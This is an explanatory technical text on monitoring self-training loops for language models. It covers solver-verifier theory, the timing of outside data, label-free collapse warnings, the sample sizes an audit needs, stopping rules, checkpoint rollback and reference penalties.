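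Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, argue that a limited amount of outside data can enter at any stage with little effect on the result. Their theory describes a model that trains on its own best answers. The solver uncertainty, Uₛ, is the average negative log-probability of a single answer. The verifier uncertainty, Uᵥ, is the same quantity for the best of several answers, as chosen by the model itself. The theory treats lower uncertainty as greater ability and assumes that the gap between the two drives learning:

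dUₛ/dt = −αE,  dUᵥ/dt = −βE,  E ≈ k(Uₛ − Uᵥ) − b

Here t is the number of epochs, and α, β, k and b are constants. Because α is larger than β, the solver catches up with the verifier, the gap shrinks exponentially and both uncertainties level off. Curves of this shape closely fitted ten epochs of measurements from Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. For another model, with one billion weights, the fitted rate was 0.244 per epoch. At that rate, 90% of the eventual change happens within about 9.4 epochs (ln(10)/0.244). A developer could fit such a curve to the first few epochs to estimate when further training will stop being worth the compute.

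The equations predict only a plateau. They can't represent a collapse, because a model that grows confident in wrong answers also becomes less uncertain.

In the theory, outside data improve the verifier by dividing its uncertainty by 1 + γηₜ, where ηₜ is the share of the outside data that arrives in epoch t and γ measures how useful the data are. Sun and colleagues derive an approximate solution in which only the total amount of outside data matters, but in the original equations the timing can matter too. Suppose the solver's uncertainty starts at 10 and the verifier's at 6, the gap between them shrinks by a fifth each epoch, and the solver improves three times as fast as the verifier. After ten epochs without outside data, the solver's uncertainty is 4.64. If outside data cut the verifier's uncertainty by a fifth in the first epoch, the solver ends at 3.04. If the same cut comes in the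 eighth epoch, the solver ends at 4.00, which is 40% of the benefit of the early cut.

The experiments show a similar pattern. The researchers replaced some of the model's chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model, so no people were involved. The table gives accuracy on the mathematics problems used for training.

| When the outside answers entered | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
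|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.08 | 49.16 |
| All in the first epoch | 46.33 | 53.48 |
| An equal share in every epoch | 46.56 | 52.74 |
| All in the eighth epoch | 45.83 | 51.31 |

The schedules differ by at most 2.2 points, which is small compared with the 13 to 15 points that self-training had already added, but large compared with the gain from the outside answers themselves. For Llama, outside answers added 4.3 points when given in the first epoch and about half that when given in the eighth. One reason may be that a question kept its outside answer in all later epochs, so early answers were used for longer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, outside answers brought almost no gain for one model and a small loss for the other, whatever the schedule.

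These results support a weaker claim than the paper makes. The exact round of human input may not matter much, as long as the model has several rounds left to learn from the data. The case for early input is stronger when there is a risk of collapse.

### Adding outside questions when the loop stops teaching

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, tested a version of the third schedule. Their warning sign is learnable information gain, which measures how much of a round's text is new. After each round, a program trains a small language model, with 160 million weights, on that round's questions and answers. It then measures how well the small model predicts the next round:

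Cₜ = L(Dₜ) − L(Dₜ₋₁)

Dₜ is the text of round t, and L is the average negative log-probability per token under the small model trained on round t − 1. The gain is L for the new text minus L for the old text, so if these are 1.5 and 1.2, the gain is 0.3. The program ends the loop when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

If the small model fitted the earlier round perfectly, the gain would equal the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy, a measure of how varied the text is. Suppose one round's questions are split evenly between multiplication and fractions, and 90% of the next round's are about multiplication. Counting only the type of question, the divergence is 0.368, but the entropy falls by 0.368, so the gain is zero. A narrowing loop can therefore trigger the alarm, as it should. Fresh nonsense would not trigger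 it, because the small model would predict it poorly. A loop that alternated between two old sets of questions would not trigger it either, because the program compares each round only with the one before.

The researchers ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds on a Qwen3 model with four billion weights. In the simplest loop, accuracy on separate problems peaked at 43.0% in round four and fell to 28.9% by round 15. The gain, which is measured without labels, had reached zero in round three, one round before the peak. Four other label-free measures, which tracked the spread of rewards, the model's uncertainty about its next token and the variety of its wording, fluctuated but did not signal the decline.

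Across all six methods, information gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Accuracy averaged 39.0% after the final round, compared with 46.3% when stopping by information gain and 47.0% when stopping with a labelled check set. The best checkpoints, chosen using the test scores, averaged 47.1%. The label-free rule therefore recovered about 90% of the accuracy lost by training past the best checkpoint, and using labels recovered most of the rest.

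The number of rounds before the peak differs between studies. R-Zero reached its best score in round nine in this study, but after three rounds in the R-Diverse experiments, so a rule such as "stop after five rounds" is unsafe to copy. The alarm also needs checking when the task changes. After a switch from mathematics to coding, it came two rounds after the peak, until Wang and colleagues retrained the small model on the first round of coding.

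After the loop stopped, training continued on questions from open mathematics collections. The program discarded the supplied answers, so training still relied on a vote among the model's own answers. People contributed at most the choice and wording of the questions.

To choose questions, the program trained one small model on the loop's correct answers and another on its incorrect ones. It kept questions that were new compared with the latest round and looked more like the problems the solver got wrong. This raised the mathematics average from 53.6 to 55.7. But the vote determined which answers counted as wrong, so a popular mistake would count as correct, and the program might skip questions that could reveal it.

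The researchers didn't add the same questions at the start or at regular intervals, so the gain doesn't show that waiting is better. Waiting did let them choose questions that targeted weaknesses they could now see. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a team has little reason to wait if it already knows what its model lacks.

### Reading the warning signs

Each common warning sign can appear for an innocent reason or stay quiet when something is wrong.

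| Warning sign | Human answers needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the check set falls | Once, if the items stay the same | A broad average can hide a failure on the loop's own kind of problem |
| Pseudo-labels become less accurate | For new questions each round | Harder questions lower the figure even if the solver is as good as before |
| Answers become less varied | None | Attempts also agree more when the model has learned the right answer |
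| Questions become longer | None | The extra text may be padding or real difficulty |
| Self-reward rises above true accuracy | For some of the training problems | The gap can widen long before performance on new problems suffers |
| Information gain approaches zero | None | New but worthless text keeps the gain high |

Pseudo-label accuracy can fall because the questions get harder, even if the solver hasn't got worse. Suppose the solver's votes are right on 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If the share of easy questions drops from 70% in the first round to 30% in the third, accuracy falls from 78% to 62%. R-Zero's reported fall, from 79% to 63%, was almost the same size. To separate the two causes, the team can also have each new solver vote on a fixed set of old questions. If accuracy on that set holds steady, the new questions are more likely the cause.

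Answer variety has a similar problem, since both learning and collapse reduce it. Wang and colleagues tested the model from their simplest loop on the same 500 problems at several stages, allowing eight attempts per problem. Between rounds 4 and 15, the average number of distinct correct solution methods per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt also fell, from 75% to 56%. A model that was only giving its right answers more consistently would lose variety but still solve as many problems in eight attempts. The share of problems solved therefore helps distinguish learning from collapse, though measuring it requires an answer key.

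Longer questions can inflate a variety score that counts distinct word pairs, but they tend to lower one that measures the share of pairs that are distinct, because common phrases recur. Comparing samples with the same number of words avoids much of this distortion. Wang and colleagues matched the lengths of adjacent rounds in this way, and their stopping rule chose the same round in 96% of trials.

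A gap between self-reward and true accuracy is the most direct sign of self-confirmation, but it is hard to know how large a gap should stop a run. When Pu and colleagues let 5% of failed programs through the gate from the start, stopping at a gap of 0.4 would have ended a run that still looked healthy. When they introduced the same leak later, a sharp fall followed, so a widening gap is a reason to inspect the training data even if every other score looks good.

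The check set needs varied problems, with separate scores for groups such as harder problems and problems in other languages. Lin found that gains on the training problems did not carry over to either of these groups, whichever training method he used.

### The model collapse step

The warning signs above apply during a run, but He et al. propose a test to find out beforehand which starting model is worth training. They train each candidate on majority votes until it breaks down and record the model collapse step, which is the training step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. Reward accuracy is the extent to which vote-based rewards match those from an answer key.

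A late collapse suggests that the model's favourite answers were mostly right to begin with. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more on the 2024 AIME from ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. The collapse step predicted this gain better than a common alternative, the difference between a model's success rate in one attempt and in 256. That alternative also fails on multiple-choice questions, because 256 guesses are almost certain to include the right choice.

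To save time, the researchers chose settings that make models collapse sooner. The main one was basing each weight update on a single problem. The seven models collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These numbers depended on the settings, but the order in which the models collapsed stayed roughly the same. A single result, such as 112 steps, therefore means little alone and can't be used to schedule checks in a run with other settings.

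The whole test used about 1.19 billion tokens, with 32 problems per step, eight attempts per problem and up to 7,000 tokens per attempt. Full training of all seven models with an answer key used 6.66 billion, 5.6 times as many. The saving is greatest for weak models. By the same calculation, the model that failed at step 14 needed about a 38th of the tokens of a full run, and the one that lasted 195 steps needed more than a third.

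He et al. say that the test needs no answer key, but their definition requires comparing rewards with one. A team without a key would have to label a sample of the training problems at each stage. If none of 300 sampled rewards for winning answers is deserved, the true share of deserved rewards among them all is probably below 1%.

The seven models also provide limited evidence for the correlation. Three collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. The test looks useful for rejecting poor candidates, but less useful for choosing between two good ones. The 1% threshold comes too late to be used for stopping a real run, because almost every reward is wrong by then.

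### How many items an audit needs

Suppose a model answers 70% of a 400-item check set correctly. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400) = 0.045

or about 4.5 points either way. If the next check uses 400 different items and shows 66%, chance could easily explain the fall.

A team that wants to catch a real fall needs more items than this margin suggests. Let p₁ be the old accuracy and p₂ the new one. Suppose the team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, looks only for falls, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With fresh items at both checks, each check needs about

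n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

items. For a fall from 70% to 65%, that is about 1,080. With 400 items per check, the team would miss such a fall more often than not. At five minutes an item, 1,080 answers take 90 hours, and a team with fresh items in every round would have to find those hours 12 times over, plus once for the starting measurement.

Reusing the same items saves most of this work, because people answer them once and a program can score each new model against the stored answers. It also reduces the number of items needed, because the hard and easy items are the same in both checks and only the items whose results change matter. For example, if 5% of items change from wrong to right between two checks, the overall score falls only if more than 5% change from right to wrong.

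| Fall in accuracy | Fresh items for each check | Items if the team reuses them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 67% | 2,960 | 890 |
| 70% to 65% | 1,080 | 370 |
| 70% to 60% | 280 | 120 |

Reusing items reduces the number needed by less if answers change a lot at random. If 20% of items went from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, detecting the same five-point fall would take about 860 reused items. Averaging several attempts at each item reduces random changes, and it uses computing power instead of human time.

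Reusing a check set carries risks, because its items, or close copies of them, may end up in the training data. The items may also become unlike the problems the model now faces. Choosing among many checkpoints with one check set also favours those that happened to do well on its items. Suppose 15 checkpoints are equally good, with a true accuracy of 70%, and any two of them differ on 15% of 400 items. On average, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.4 points above its true accuracy. The team can replace part of the check set every few rounds and score the model on old and new items together to keep the results comparable. It can also keep a second set that it uses only once, to measure the checkpoint it finally chooses.

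Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. If each of 12 independent checks has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Checks that share a baseline or items aren't independent, so the real figure will usually be lower, but still well above 5%. A stricter threshold for each check can bring the overall risk back to 5%, but each check then needs about 2,120 fresh items instead of 1,080.

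Requiring two alarms in a row takes less work and, if the checks are independent, lowers the overall risk of a false alarm to below 3%. However, the loop runs for at least one more round before it stops, and there is only a 64% chance that the first two checks after a real fall both detect it. The rule therefore suits slow drift. If a model can collapse within 20 steps, it makes more sense to pause at the first alarm and repeat the check with new items.

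The team with 1,200 answers could put 370 into a reusable check set and use 30 per round, or 360 in total, to measure how often votes on new questions are right. Thirty answers give a margin of error of about 16 points, and the team would have to combine three rounds to reduce it to nine. The remaining 470 answers would go to training, mostly in the early rounds, with some held back for any problem the team diagnoses.

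### Stopping and rolling back

The team should write down its stopping rule before the first round. After weeks of work, people are tempted to explain away a bad score, and a threshold chosen after seeing the results has no known false-alarm rate. The rule should state which measurements count, how large a drop matters, and whether one alarm is enough to stop. It should also set a separate limit for safety behaviour, because better mathematics can't make up for a model that refuses fewer harmful requests.

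Checkpoints have to be frequent enough to capture the model near its best. In Lin's 200-step run, which peaked within 50 steps, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps could have missed most of the improvement. Storing checkpoints costs much less than retraining, so the team can save them often and delete most of them later.

To restore a self-play loop, the team needs matching copies of the solver, the question-setter, the training pool, any trained judge and the reference model. Restoring only the solver's weights is not enough, because the question-setter may also have drifted and the pool may contain bad problems that the solver would learn from again. In the experiments of Pu and colleagues, the pool held up to 16,384 problems, and the solver kept training on old ones along with the latest.

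The latest checkpoint with a good score may already be damaged. When Pu and colleagues loosened the gate at step 150, the score showed no damage until after step 400. Someone who looked only at the score would restore the checkpoint from step 400, when the gate had already been admitting bad programs for 250 steps. If the team can tell when the fault began, it is safer to restore the last checkpoint from before then. Otherwise, the team can sample the training items behind each checkpoint and go back until their quality is acceptable.

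With the loop stopped, the team can test its parts separately:

| Test | Likely fault if the result is poor |
|---|---|
| The latest solver attempts the first round's questions | The solver has lost ability |
| People read a sample of new questions that passed the gate | The gate admits bad questions |
| People answer sound new questions and compare their answers with the votes | The pseudo-labels are unreliable |
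| People check outputs that the judge accepted | The judge has a blind spot |
| People sort old and new questions by topic and method | The question-setter has narrowed |

Adding human answers before running these tests can waste the answers. For example, when ambiguous Python programs caused loops without a gate to collapse, more labels would not have addressed the cause. Labels help directly when the questions are sound but the votes are wrong. If the questions have become less varied, new seeds or documents help, and if the judge keeps missing a type of error, it needs to be refreshed.

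After the repair, the team should restart from the restored version and change only the faulty part. If it also changes the learning rate and adds new data, it won't know which change worked. A simple test is to run the repaired loop past the point where the old one failed. One success may be luck, though, as the uneven results of Lin's stopping rule suggest.

### Reference penalties and resets

As further safeguards that need no new human input, the team can penalise the model for moving away from a reference copy or restart it from an earlier version.

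A penalty limits total drift more when the reference model stays fixed. In the earlier sharpening example, with a penalty weight β of 1, the probability of the majority answer could rise from 0.6 to 0.97 over three rounds because each round used the latest model as the reference. If the original model remains the reference, the probability stops at 0.80. Wang and colleagues replaced the reference every round, so their penalty set no final limit on how far the model could drift.

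A fixed reference limits improvement in the same way. With β = 1, the probability of a correct answer could rise only from 1% to 2.7%. Developers therefore tend to choose a small β. Pu and colleagues used 0.01 in all their runs. In theory, this lets the odds of a favoured answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β), or e¹⁰⁰. GRPO rescales the rewards, so this number shouldn't be taken literally, but such a weak penalty may explain why the loops without a gate still collapsed. Lin also reports that constraints of this kind failed to prevent collapse in his experiments.

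Restarting from the original model in every round, as in STaR and ReST-EM, is a stronger measure because changes to the weights can't build up. Drift can still pass through the training data, which a later version of the model generated. Restarting also takes more computing power, since the model has to relearn in each round what it learned in the previous one.

A penalty or a restart can preserve or recover only what the earlier model had. If that model usually answered 398 to 17 × 24, going back to it restores the error, and correcting the error still requires an answer from outside the loop.
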